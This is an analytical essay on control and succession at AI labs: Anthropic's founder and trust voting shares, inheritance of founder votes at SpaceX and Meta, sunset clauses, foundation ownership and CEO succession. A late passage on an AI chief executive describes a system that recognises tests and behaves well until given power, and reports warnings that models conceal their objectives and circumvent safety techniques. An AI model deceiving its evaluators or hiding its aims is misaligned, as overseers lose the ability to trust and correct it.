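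The trust is a much better check on investors. Even if every Class A holder wanted Anthropic to release its models sooner, they could not elect a director against the founders' wishes. If the founders joined them, they could still fill only a minority of the seats. The trust's directors and the founders could also each block a sale of the company that the other wanted.

So the trust can reliably protect Anthropic from its stockholders, but it needs the staff's support to protect the company from its founders. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company "indefinitely". I think they might have to give way if a scandal divided the employees, or if some of the founders sided with the trust.

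### When the founders disagree

Class F is a single share, so the seven founders have to decide together how to vote it. If most of them agree, all of its 50.1% goes the same way. If they can't agree, the share follows the votes of the public's Class A shares. For example, if the founders were deadlocked on a proposal that 60% of Class A supported, Class F would follow Class A and the proposal would pass, as it would if Class F did not exist.

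Seven founders voting on a yes-or-no question can tie only if somebody abstains. Six could split three against three, and the side with the public's support would win, so three founders who agreed with the public would have no reason to compromise with the other three. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei holds irrevocable proxies to vote the shares of two charities. These would give him a small extra advantage in such a dispute if they count towards the Class A result.

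If each founder has one vote and directing the share requires a majority of the founders who remain, fewer votes are needed as founders leave.

| Founders remaining | Needed to direct the 50.1% |
|---|---|
| 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 2 or fewer, for 90 days | Class F ends |

Class F's voting power would therefore be most concentrated shortly before the class ended. If Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are brother and sister, were two of the last three founders, they could outvote all the public stockholders without anyone else's support. A rule that reduced Class F's share of the vote as founders left, for example to 40% when four remained, would have avoided this.

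### When the founders leave

Class F ends once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. This sunset clause depends on founders leaving rather than on a fixed date, so nobody can say when it will take effect. If each founder independently had a 5% chance of leaving each year, it would take about 21 years on average for five to leave, or about ten years if the chance were 10%. They might also leave together, as several did when they quit OpenAI to start Anthropic.

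A founder's heirs would not inherit any part of Class F in the ordinary way, because the LLC owns the share. They could still inherit the founder's Class A stock. If the founder had given none of it away, that stock would be worth about $20 billion at the offer price but carry only around 1% of the general vote.

However, the prospectus lets each founder name successors in a confidential, ranked list, Dina reports. A ranking is sensible, because the first choice may have died or may not want the job. The secrecy is harder to defend. It protects the people on the lists from lobbying and lets a founder change the order without offending anyone, but it also keeps public stockholders from finding out who might one day help direct half the votes in a company that may build AGI. Anthropic's founders have thought about succession, whereas Musk had barely considered in 2017 what would happen to his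 control when he died, according to Altman.

Lichtenberg's account refers to "the seven founders" themselves, which suggests that successors do not count towards the minimum of three. If so, a list matters only while at least three of the original seven remain, and a successor would take over a founder's part in the decisions for a time but could not preserve the founders' majority. If successors do count, Class F could continue after all seven founders are gone, and the sunset clause would have very little effect.

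Press coverage has paid less attention to what happens if a founder is dismissed or becomes too ill to decide. The LLC's members may differ from Anthropic's managers, so a dismissed founder could still have a part in Class F. If Dario Amodei stayed in the LLC after the board dismissed him, he could help choose the directors whom the trust does not elect, and could press for his own return. If dismissal removed a founder from the LLC, the trust's directors could end Class F by dismissing five founders, which would give the founders a strong reason to overrule the trust first. A founder who was too ill to take part but remained a member might turn a majority into a deadlock. Rules on these points would belong in the founders' agreement, which Anthropic filed alongside the trust's.

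### Who holds power after that?

Once Class F is gone, the Class A holders have the whole general vote, but they can use it to elect only a minority of directors. The trustees would still choose the majority, and Class T has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. Five people who choose one another would make the final decision on who leads the company, without the founders' votes to balance theirs.

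The board would also divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, KSL reports. If it had nine directors, five of them chosen by the trust, someone who bought every Class A share could win at most four seats and would have to wait up to three years to fill them all. The staggered terms add little protection while the trust controls the majority. They would matter more if Class T ended, because a buyer would then need to win two annual elections to take over the board.

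Anthropic has planned for that possibility too, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If someone with no commitment to the mission acquired Class T, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but those would be a weak defence on their own. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) argues that the prospectus leaves the company "wiggle room", and directors chosen by a new owner could give profit much more weight without breaking Delaware law.

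## Who gets a founder's votes when the founder dies or leaves?

Most controlling founders choose who gets their votes, and they usually choose family. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI lab xAI in February 2026, and Meta, which develops AI models under Mark Zuckerberg, both let relatives inherit shares with ten votes each. Neither company has a parent organisation with a public mission that could take over the votes, or a clause like Anthropic's, which ends the founders' special share after enough of them have gone.

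### Where the votes can go

A founder's controlling votes have five main destinations.

| Destination | Who chooses the next holder | Who can remove a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Heirs | The founder, by will, or the law if there is no will | Nobody, as long as they keep the shares |
| Family trust | The founder, who writes the terms and names the first trustees | A court, or anyone the terms give that power |
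| Fellow founders | The founders, under an agreement among themselves | The other founders, if the agreement allows it |
| Foundation | Usually the foundation's own board | The rest of that board, a regulator or a court |
| Ordinary stockholders, at one vote per share | Nobody, since anyone can buy shares | Other stockholders, by outvoting the holder |

Inheritance can also split up a founder's control. If the founder of Beacon, the invented company, left the ten-vote shares equally to three children, each would have about 20% of the general vote. Any two would have 39%, slightly less than the staff's 41%, so the staff could decide whenever the children disagreed.

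A family trust keeps the votes together, but its trustees normally owe their duty to the family members who benefit from it. If a trustee turned down a high bid for Beacon because the buyer planned to end its safety testing, the founder's grandchildren might sue over the money they lost. To protect the trustee, the founder would need to write the mission into the trust's terms.

Fellow founders know the company best, but leaving votes to them can concentrate power in one person. DoorDash's charter (available on the filings site CapEdge) lets other holders of its shares with extra votes give their voting power to Tony Xu, the chief executive, without losing those extra votes.

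Ordinary stockholders are the easiest controllers to replace, because no single one of them has to be trusted. But a mission-driven lab usually wants to protect its decisions from them.

### What happens to Musk's and Zuckerberg's votes?

SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a version of its prospectus, put Musk's share of the votes after the listing at about 82%, nearly all from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of the investor network PRI, puts Zuckerberg's share at more than 61%. SpaceX's *Restated Certificate of Formation* (June 2026) and Facebook's *Restated Certificate of Incorporation* (2012) set the rules for passing on these votes. Facebook restated its charter when it became Meta, but Meta (2021) told investors that the name change did not affect their rights.

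| Event | SpaceX | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| The founder dies | Relatives, family trusts and nonprofits they control keep ten votes per share | Relatives and family trusts keep ten votes per share, but gifts to most charities drop to one |
| The founder resigns or loses the job | No change to shares he fully owns | No change |
| The founder becomes incapacitated | No automatic change | No automatic change |
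| An outsider buys the shares | One vote per share | One vote per share |
| The special shares fall below half of the general vote | They still elect 51% of the board | They no longer guarantee control of the board |

SpaceX's list of permitted relatives includes ex-spouses, siblings and siblings' descendants, and anyone who receives the shares can pass them on to their own relatives. A share could go from Musk to a brother, then to the brother's wife and then to her sister, and still have ten votes. In a few decades, people with no family connection to Musk could control the company.

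Musk's heirs could sell nearly all the shares they inherited and still choose most of SpaceX's board. As long as a single Class B share exists, Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which means five on a board of nine. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected to this rule in a letter to the company and treated it as a separate problem from Class B's ten votes per share (CII 2026).

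Musk's heirs would not inherit his job. The charter makes him chairman and chief executive if he is willing, and requires a majority of the Class B votes to remove him, but these provisions apply only to Musk. The board would choose his successor, and since the heirs could elect most of the board, they could get one of themselves appointed.

Musk would probably lose some votes by leaving. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two awards, totalling about 1.3 billion Class B shares, which he can already vote but does not yet fully own. To earn the larger award, he must still work at SpaceX when it meets a series of targets, including a colony of a million people on Mars. If he died or resigned first, he would presumably forfeit the shares and their 13 billion votes. The family would keep its right to elect 51% of the board, and those directors could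 issue it new Class B shares, up to the limit in the charter.

Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) point out in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance* that if Musk died or lost his faculties, control of SpaceX would presumably go to his heirs or to whoever manages the trusts that hold his shares. The prospectus doesn't name these people, so investors can't judge them. According to Altman, Musk suggested during the 2017 talks that control of OpenAI might pass to his children. SpaceX's charter would allow control of SpaceX to pass to them.

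Zuckerberg has also chosen privately who will get his shares. According to a Meta risk warning reproduced in TipRanks' *Risk Factors*, they will go to "the persons or entities that he has designated". But his heirs would find it harder to keep control than Musk's, because Meta's Class B shares have no board seats of their own. Each ten-vote share drops to one vote when an outsider buys it, so if all of Zuckerberg's 61% of the votes comes from these shares, his heirs would lose their majority after selling about a third of them.

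Estate tax could force such a sale. The top US rate is 40%, though money left to a spouse or a charity is exempt. Heirs who sold 40% of the shares to pay the tax would keep about 47% of the votes. Even then, other stockholders could not take over quickly. Once Class B falls below half of the vote, Meta's directors move to staggered three-year terms, and stockholders can remove them only for cause. Class B holders could also veto a sale of the company until their shares fell below 35% of the vote.

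In 2016 Meta, then called Facebook, proposed a stricter rule under which Zuckerberg's special votes would have ended after he left the company's leadership. The rule was part of a plan to create a new class of shares without votes, which would have let him give away most of his wealth and keep control. Stockholders sued over the new shares, and Facebook dropped the whole plan in 2017, including the limit on his votes.

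### The case against permanent control

The best-known argument against arrangements like these is *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, by the law professors Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017). They accept, for the sake of argument, that giving a founder extra votes may be good for a company when it first sells shares, but they argue that the arrangement gets worse with time.

Sumner Redstone controlled the media company Viacom. When it adopted dual-class stock in 1990, he was one of the most successful people in Hollywood, and investors had good reason to want him in charge. By 2016 he was 93, and Viacom's former chief executive alleged in a lawsuit that he could no longer stand, read or speak coherently. In a deposition, Redstone didn't respond when asked for his original family name. Public investors owned about 90% of the company's equity but had no say in the fight over who controlled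 it. The parties settled, so no court ruled on whether he was competent. After his death, the votes were due to stay in a trust for decades, and most of its trustees had no proven experience of leading a large public company.

Redstone's case shows why the benefit of founder control fades. A founder's special talent is worth most in the early years, and it can disappear as the founder ages or the industry changes. An heir may never have had it. Meanwhile the drawbacks grow, because founders often sell shares to diversify and are left with full control but little of their own money at risk.

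Bebchuk and Kastiel also explain why founders don't give up the votes once the arrangement stops working. Suppose Beacon would be worth $20 million more if its founder accepted one vote per share. With 5% of the equity, the founder would gain $1 million. A founder who values the salary, influence and favours that come with control at $3 million will refuse, and the other owners will miss out on $19 million. A founder with a smaller stake would gain less from the change and so has a stronger reason to refuse.

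Their remedy is a fixed term of ten or fifteen years, which stockholders unconnected to the founder could vote to extend.

Robert Jackson (2018), then a new commissioner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, also opposed permanent special votes because he thought they would create a "corporate royalty". According to Oxford Law Blogs' (2018) summary of his speech, investors would be stuck for generations with managers who had inherited control "through family ties, not merit", which he considered contrary to democratic principles. IR Impact's *SEC’s Jackson rejects permanent dual-class stock* (2018) reports that he saw advantages in dual-class stock for a limited time, but that almost half of the companies that had listed with it over the previous 15 years had set no time limit.

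Jackson's office also found that companies with permanent special votes had similar valuations to those with sunset clauses soon after listing, but traded at a significant discount to them seven or more years later. This fits Bebchuk and Kastiel's prediction, but it is only suggestive because founders who agree to a sunset clause may differ in other ways from those who refuse one.

The argument that the share price already reflects the votes has some force for the founder's own lifetime, but a buyer in 2026 can hardly put a price on the judgment of a grandchild who hasn't been born. The argument also doesn't apply to people outside the company who have never bought a share but could be harmed by a dangerous AI system.

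Another reply is that founders would keep their companies private if they couldn't have permanent control. Some founders may, but an AI lab that needs hundreds of billions of dollars would find it harder to do without public investors, so it is less able than most companies to refuse a time limit.

*Why Dual-Class Stock* (2018), a direct response to Jackson, attributes dual-class stock to changes in corporate governance since the 1980s, including the changing role of institutional investors. It argues that dual-class stock is a defence against pressure from the stock market, and that regulators should deal with that pressure. This explains why a founder wants protection from investors, but not why the founder's children should have it.

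Bebchuk and Kastiel want control to return to stockholders because they are asking what makes a company most valuable to all its owners. A lab with a public mission has a better reason to disagree. If the founder's votes existed to stop investors from rushing a release, giving those votes to investors would remove that safeguard. The lab could accept everything they write about ageing founders and unfit heirs and still give the votes to someone else, such as a foundation.

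### How sunset clauses work, and how they fail

A sunset clause can have more than one trigger. Under one company's terms, also on CapEdge, a holder's special shares become ordinary ones when the holder sells them, when the holder dies, or on a final date, whichever comes first.

**A date** leaves less room for dispute than any other trigger. CII wants special votes to end within seven years of a listing unless each class of stock votes separately to keep them. Without separate votes, a founder with most of the votes could extend the deadline alone. The clause also has to cover mergers, because a founder might try to avoid the deadline by merging the company into a new one with new special shares.

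The weakness of a fixed time limit is that nobody can know what the company will be doing when it expires. If Anthropic had adopted a seven-year limit when it listed, its founders' majority would have ended in November 2033. That could be long after AGI, or the month in which the company was deciding whether to release it. An investor who wanted a quicker release could buy shares in 2032 and wait for the founders to lose their majority.

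A clause that ends a founder's votes at **death** may not work if the founder has put the shares in a trust or company, which does not die. Facebook's charter provides that such an entity generally keeps its status after the founder's death. The clause would have to name the founder as a person, whoever legally owned the shares. It would also need to cover incapacity and set out how doctors or a court would determine it, or the company could end up like Viacom under Redstone.

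If a founder's voting control ends as soon as the founder dies or leaves, the company loses its leader and its controlling stockholder on the same day. A buyer could then make an offer while the board is still looking for a new chief executive. A one-year delay before that control ends would reduce this risk.

A **departure** clause takes away a founder's votes when the founder leaves the job, which makes sense if the founder was given them because of skill. A founder can evade the clause by keeping a title such as executive chair and doing very little. The clause also gives a founder who expects to be fired a reason to replace the directors first. If it covers every kind of leave, a founder who takes a year off for cancer treatment might lose the votes.

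A **minimum-stake rule** ends the founder's special votes when the founder's stake falls below a set share of the company, such as 5%. This addresses Bebchuk and Kastiel's worry about founders with little money at risk. But founders who need cash can stay above the threshold by borrowing against their shares instead of selling them. The SpaceX and Facebook charters both allow this as long as the founder continues to vote the shares. Founders can also ask the board for new shares.

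In a mission-driven company, a stake trigger may punish the wrong behaviour. Under such a clause, Anthropic's founders could lose their votes for keeping their promise to give away most of their shares. Raising money could also trigger the clause. If Beacon sold 100 new shares to pay for computing, its founder's stake would fall from 5% to 2.5% even though the founder had sold nothing.

No trigger avoids all these problems. A lab could reduce the damage from bad timing by deciding in advance who receives the votes and by transferring them gradually, for instance a fifth each year. It could also let a body with no financial stake postpone the change once, for a few months, if the trigger came during an emergency.

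### How well do heirs do?

In *Inherited Control and Firm Performance* (2006), Francisco Pérez-González studied 335 changes of chief executive at listed American companies with a founding family or another large shareholder. In 122 of them, the new chief executive was related by blood or marriage to the old one, to a founder or to a large shareholder. Profitability and market value relative to assets declined at these companies compared with those that promoted someone unrelated. The decline was concentrated at companies where the relative had not attended a selective college, which suggests that the families had passed over better candidates.

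The comparison could make heirs look responsible for poor results that had other causes. Families may choose a relative when the business is already in trouble and no good outsider wants the job, or when it is doing so well that anyone could run it and profits are about to fall.

In *Inside the Family Firm* (2007), Morten Bennedsen, Pérez-González and two colleagues used the sex of a departing chief executive's first child to study how family succession affects company performance. They examined 5,334 successions at Danish companies. A relative took over in 39% of cases when the first child was a boy, compared with about 29% when it was a girl. The sex of a first child is nearly random, and there is little reason to think it affects profits except through the choice of successor. So if companies whose departing leaders had a boy first did worse after the succession, the extra family appointments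 were probably the cause.

The first-born-son group had about 10 more family successions per 100 companies. If profits as a percentage of assets fell by, say, 0.4 points more on average in that group, and the extra successions caused the whole difference, each one must have reduced its company's figure by about 4 points, because a tenth of 4 is 0.4. Bennedsen and colleagues estimated that the fall was in fact at least 4 points. This was much larger than their estimate from simply comparing family and outside successors, so the simple comparison had made heirs look better than they were. The damage was greatest in larger companies, in fast-growing industries and in industries with highly skilled workers, and an AI lab fits all three descriptions.

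This is strong evidence against making an heir chief executive, but much weaker evidence against letting an heir inherit votes. Both studies compared companies run by relatives with companies run by outsiders. A family can keep the votes and hire an outside chief executive, as many of the companies that did better in these studies probably did. Heirs with a majority of the votes could still appoint themselves, so a founder who left votes to family might also bar relatives from being chief executive.

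Profit is also an imperfect guide to how well an heir would serve a mission. An heir who manages badly will probably supervise safety badly too, since both require choosing good people and noticing when something is wrong. But in these studies, as in Ritter's figures on founder control, money spent on longer testing would count as a loss. The studies also can't show whether a founder's children would share the founder's values, which matters far more to a mission than a few points of profit.

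### Foundations that own companies

A founder who distrusts both heirs and investors can leave the votes to a foundation. Foundations have controlled Danish companies for more than a century. J. C. Jacobsen, who founded the brewer Carlsberg, set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science. After falling out with his son Carl, he left it the brewery. A foundation also controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. Each foundation owns well under half of its company's shares but has about three-quarters of the votes.

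*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Steen Thomsen and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish companies owned by foundations survived longer than others, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often. In figures often quoted from this research, about 60% of foundation-owned companies last 40 years, compared with about 10% of other companies. Foundation ownership alone can't explain such a large gap. Founders rarely create a foundation to own a failing business, so these companies had usually proved themselves before the foundation took over. The lower turnover of managers could also mean that nobody was removing bad ones.

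Thomsen and Caspar Rose (2004) compared listed Danish companies in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* and found that those with foundation owners did no worse than the rest, even though a foundation has no owners of its own to demand profits. This suggests that a company can succeed commercially without a controlling owner who personally gets rich from it.

In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2013) studied 113 Danish foundation-owned companies and found that companies were more profitable when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's managers. The separation may not be the cause, since a well-run foundation might choose both a separate board and good managers. Still, the finding counts against OpenAI's largely shared boards. If separation helps a foundation judge a company's business, it should help at least as much with judging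 whether a model is safe.

The boards of Danish foundations usually choose their own new members, as the board of OpenAI's Foundation does. But a public authority supervises the foundations and can remove board members for serious misconduct. At Carlsberg, the founder arranged for the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters to choose the foundation's board from among the academy's own members. The academy gains nothing from higher beer sales and has its own reputation to protect. An AI lab could similarly let a scientific academy fill some of the seats on its foundation or trust, which would make it harder for existing members to pick only people who agree with them.

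A foundation can have real power over the company it controls. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation disagreed with Novo Nordisk's board about how much to change the board's membership after sales growth and the share price slumped. The chair and six other directors agreed to leave, and the foundation's own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over as chair of the company. The foundation got its way, unlike OpenAI's directors in 2023, but it was acting for commercial reasons. A foundation that wanted to hold back a profitable product would face much more opposition from staff and investors.

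An AI lab's foundation might have to stop its company from selling its best product, and none of the Danish research covers that situation. Carlsberg's foundation pays for science out of the brewer's profits, so higher profits normally help both. The Danish companies show that a foundation can hold control for generations without ruining the business, but their foundations have rarely had to decide whether to give up billions of dollars to prevent a harm that might never happen.

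## Who takes over when the chief executive goes?

Founders can leave their votes to anyone they like, but a company's board chooses its next chief executive. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly named a successor to its chief executive. Fidji Simo, who seemed the most likely successor at OpenAI, gave up her job in July 2026 because of illness. Sam Altman has said he eventually wants to hand his job to an AI system.

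Large companies replace their chief executives every few years. Business Chief's *Why is OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Eyeing a Career in Farming?* cites a Harvard Law School study which found that the median tenure of chief executives at the large American companies in the S&P 500 fell from six years in 2013 to 4.8 years in 2022. Altman has run OpenAI since 2019 and Dario Amodei has run Anthropic since 2021, so both have stayed longer than the 2022 median.

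### What a succession plan contains

The most urgent part of a succession plan is the name of someone who could take over tomorrow. If the chief executive has a stroke on Sunday, someone must be able to approve spending on Monday and, at an AI lab, stop a training run. The stand-in should have agreed to this in advance. It helps if they don't want the job permanently, because the board can then consider other people without starting a fight.

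Preparing a permanent successor takes years. A board usually picks a few insiders, gives each a bigger part of the company to run, and gets to know them without the chief executive present. It can also search outside the company, but that may take months, and an outsider has to win over staff who have never met them.

The plan should also define what triggers it. A death or resignation is obvious, but an illness may get worse slowly, and the chief executive may be the last to admit it. A board could agree, for example, to meet after 30 days of absence and to start a search after 90. The independent directors should make the final choice, because the outgoing chief executive, despite knowing the candidates best, may prefer someone loyal, or someone weak who will make their own tenure look good by comparison.

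A board needs a separate succession plan for dismissing the chief executive, because the natural stand-in is often the chief executive's closest ally. In 2023, OpenAI's directors appointed two interim chief executives in five days.

The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to adopt guidelines on succession, including in emergencies. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, has no such rule. Companies rarely publish the candidates' names, because people left off the list might resign and rivals would know whom to hire.

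### Judging candidates on the mission

A board can see sales figures every quarter, but a leader who skips safety tests can look excellent for years because most of those tests would have found nothing. To judge a candidate's commitment to the mission, the board therefore has to look at the candidate's decisions as well as their results.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would be a good thing to ask candidates for chief executive about. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company refused to let its models be used for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Donald Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic's directors could ask candidates whether they would have refused too, and what else they would refuse,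 although every candidate would know which answer the directors wanted to hear.

A decision in which the candidate gave something up is better evidence. The board could put a possible successor in charge of a product years in advance and see what happens when the safety staff ask for a delay. It could also talk to people who argued with the candidate and lost.

Choosing a chief executive poses an extra legal problem for OpenAI, because its directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests on safety issues but may weigh them on most others. The choice involves both kinds of issue, since the new chief executive would run the business and have management's final say on releasing models. The directors could sensibly rule out anyone they didn't trust with release decisions, then compare the rest as managers.

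### How much does one leader matter?

Boards tend to dismiss chief executives once trouble has started, so if a company does badly after one leaves, the departure may not be the cause. Deaths are better evidence of how losing a chief executive affects a company, because their timing usually has little to do with the business.

*Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide, 2013) examines the deaths of more than 500 founders of young Norwegian companies by comparing their companies with similar ones whose founders lived. A founder's death reduced sales by about 60% and employment by about 17% on average, and made the company less likely to survive. The companies showed no sign of recovery four years later, so the cause was more than a few months of grief and confusion.

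We can infer very little from the 60% figure about a lab with thousands of staff. The founder of a ten-person company may be its best engineer and the only person who knows the customers. If Altman died, people would still be using ChatGPT the next day. Becker and Hvide found no significant difference between the smaller and larger companies in their sample, but even the larger ones were tiny compared with OpenAI.

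Evidence from listed companies is more relevant. Timothy Quigley, Craig Crossland and Robert Campbell (2017), in *Shareholder Perceptions of the Changing Impact of CEOs*, studied 240 sudden deaths of American chief executives between 1950 and 2009. The change in share price after such news reflects how much better or worse investors expect the likely replacement to be. These changes grew markedly over the decades. Investors may be wrong, and they are judging future profits rather than safety.

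In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. They found that economic growth shifted after the deaths of autocrats, but found no such effect for democratic leaders. This suggests that one leader can matter even in a country, which is larger than any company, and that size matters less than whether other people can restrain the leader. A huge lab in which one person makes every major decision could therefore still be very exposed to losing that person.

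Absences also show how much a leader matters. *Do CEOs Matter?*, by Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon (2020), examines Danish companies whose chief executives were hospitalised. Profitability fell, especially in growing companies and in industries that rely on skilled people. The paper found no similar effect when other senior executives were hospitalised.

### OpenAI's deputies in 2026

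Simo had much of the experience a board would look for. She had taken Instacart public as its chief executive and sat on OpenAI's board. According to *Фіджі Сімо залишає посаду №2 в OpenAI* (Сизов, 2026), in the job OpenAI gave her in May 2025, the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, and the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, began reporting to her, while Altman concentrated on research, computing and safety. Many people expected her to take on more after a stock-market listing.

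Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of Applications, went on medical leave in April 2026. On 9 July she told staff that her recovery was taking longer than expected and that she would become a part-time adviser. OpenAI planned to divide her responsibilities among other executives, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI's CEO Of Applications Fidji Simo To Step Down Amid Health Struggles* (2026).

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, got the largest part of Fidji Simo's job. He had run product during her leave, and PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026) reports that he kept the ChatGPT business when she left. So OpenAI had a working stand-in for its second-in-command, and it filed for a listing while she was away.

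Other people were leaving too. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the heads of the video product Sora and of OpenAI's science work among those who left in April. The chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, left in August after eight months, and Lightcap announced that he was leaving. Meanwhile, a reorganisation had given Brockman almost the whole commercial operation, and he now answers only to Altman. "I'm a constant, Sam is a constant," he told CNBC when asked about the departures.

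Parekh interprets the changes as an attempt to turn a research lab with celebrity executives into a company with one operator before a stock market listing. That may make OpenAI faster and cheaper to run, but it also leaves fewer people who have run a large part of it. If Altman fell ill, Brockman could probably take over within a day, but it is much less clear who could then do Brockman's job.

Brockman would be a poor stand-in if the board dismissed Altman, because he resigned within hours the last time it did. The directors would need someone who had not built a career alongside Altman, possibly one of their own. Bret Taylor, the chair, has led a large software company and could at least keep OpenAI running while the board looked for a successor.

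Altman has said he plans to take up farming after he leaves the job. His only well-known proposal for a successor is an AI.

### Could an AI system be chief executive?

Press reports that Altman wants an AI successor are accurate. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an October 2025 interview on Conversations with Tyler, he said it would be shameful if OpenAI were not "the first big company run by an AI CEO". When the economist Tyler Cowen suggested that AI might run just parts of it, Altman replied, "No, the whole thing." He described the idea as a thought experiment that helped him design the organisation, but also said that someday an AI would "clearly" do his job much better than he could.

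In February 2026, Agarwal (2026) reported that Altman had told Forbes his succession plan was to hand OpenAI over to AI. He reasoned that if OpenAI wants to build AI that can run companies, it should be willing to let AI run OpenAI. That week he also told a Cisco conference that he often thinks about how OpenAI could be fully AI, according to Constellation Insights' *OpenAI's Altman on fully AI companies, open source, infrastructure* (2026). The plan would not provide a successor if Altman left tomorrow. He gave no date for the handover, and OpenAI's board has not publicly adopted the idea.

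An AI chief executive would have advantages. It would not fall ill, and the company could keep a copy. The board could test it on thousands of simulated crises, including ones in which safety conflicted with profit, before giving it any power. It would not need shares worth billions, so it would have no fortune to protect when deciding whether to go ahead with a release.

The tests are also the idea's weakest point, because a system that recognised them could behave well until it got the job. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have got better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It says its ability to measure how well its models' aims match the intended ones "may decline as a result". A board should not appoint a candidate that could be deceiving it in ways nobody knows how to detect.

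Somebody would also have to give an AI chief executive its aims and instructions. Whoever could change them would have more power over the company than the board, which depends on employees to train and check the models. If one engineer secretly made the system favour Altman, Altman would still be in charge after he officially retired. And because the company builds AI, the AI chief executive would oversee the training of the next model, which might replace it.

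Cowen objected that a chief executive has an increasingly important public role. Altman suggested he could keep that role while an AI made the decisions, and he expected people to trust other humans more than AI for a long time, "even if they shouldn't". The law also favours keeping a human in the post. Delaware requires every director to be a natural person, so an AI could not take the board seat that usually comes with the job. At a listed company, the chief executive must personally certify the accounts and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones.

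If Altman were chief executive in title but an AI made the decisions, the board could dismiss him without changing who ran the company. Unless he or his human successor had enough time and knowledge to reject the AI's decisions, they would just be signing them. An AI that advised a human chief executive would fit Altman's own call for people to control the future much better than one that ran the company.

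### Who would replace Dario Amodei?

Anthropic's board would choose. Because the trust elects most of the directors, the founders could not settle the matter with the Founder LLC's votes.

How much the trust's directors could do alone would depend on how Amodei left. In October 2026 the board had three trust directors and three others, including Amodei, and the trust's fourth seat was empty.

| Decision | Trust's directors | Other directors | Could the trust's directors decide alone? |
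|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a successor after Amodei's death, with the seat empty | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Dismissing Amodei, with the seat empty | 3 | 3 | No |
| Dismissing Amodei, with the seat filled | 4 | 3 | Yes |

This assumes that every director, including Amodei, attends and has one vote. With the seat empty, the trust's directors could still have replaced a chief executive who had died, but they could not have removed one who wanted to stay.

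Daniela Amodei, the company's president, is the obvious emergency stand-in. The Danish evidence against heirs as chief executives applies only weakly to her, because she co-founded Anthropic and has helped to run it from the start. But she also chairs the board, so she would have to step aside while the other directors discussed her. If the board dismissed the chief executive, she would have the same problem as Brockman, and the board would also be asking her to replace her brother.

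According to Nolan, the prospectus lists Dario Amodei's reputation as a risk factor. This differs from the risk of losing him, because a chief executive can damage his reputation without leaving. American companies routinely warn investors that they depend on their leaders, so a warning about losing him would tell investors little. Mowshowitz, who covers the risk factors at length, titles one part of his commentary "Anthropic Is Nothing Without Its People", echoing a slogan that OpenAI's employees posted in support of Altman in 2023.

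A new leader could also change Anthropic's direction without amending its charter. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states the company's public benefit as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A successor who thought it was 1% could pursue the same public benefit in good faith and release models much sooner. The directors should therefore ask candidates what their own estimate is and what they would do differently if it doubled.

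### Two handovers at younger labs

Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 after leaving OpenAI. On 3 July 2025 he announced that its chief executive, Daniel Gross, had left on 29 June. Sutskever became chief executive, and another co-founder, Daniel Levy, became president. Sutskever said the technical team would continue to report to him. Gross went to Meta, which had reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence.

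Sutskever didn't explain why Gross had left or mention a search or a board vote. A private company doesn't have to disclose any of this, whereas Anthropic, now that it is listed, would have to report a chief executive's departure within four business days. The change seems to have gone smoothly, probably because the researchers already worked for Sutskever, but it made the company depend even more on him.

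Inflection AI, a public benefit corporation like Anthropic, had a much harder time. In March 2024 its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, moved to Microsoft with another co-founder and most of its roughly 70 employees. Microsoft reportedly agreed to pay about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models. Inflection named Sean White chief executive straight away, and switched from running a consumer chatbot to selling AI to businesses.

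OpenAI's staff had threatened to do much the same thing four months earlier. Inflection made White chief executive on the day the job became vacant, but he took over a company without most of the people who had built its models. A lab's succession plan has to cover the research team as well as the chief executive, perhaps by giving senior researchers a reason to stay for a year after a change of leader.

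### Who benefits when a leader is hard to replace?

A board can credibly threaten to dismiss its chief executive only if replacing him would do less harm than keeping him. Suppose the directors of Beacon, the invented company, believe that their chief executive's shortcuts will do $8 million of damage, but that replacing him would cost $15 million in lost staff and customers. They will probably keep him. If they have a successor ready and the cost falls to $5 million, they can dismiss him. He can work this out too, so the threat of dismissal may be enough to make him stop taking shortcuts.

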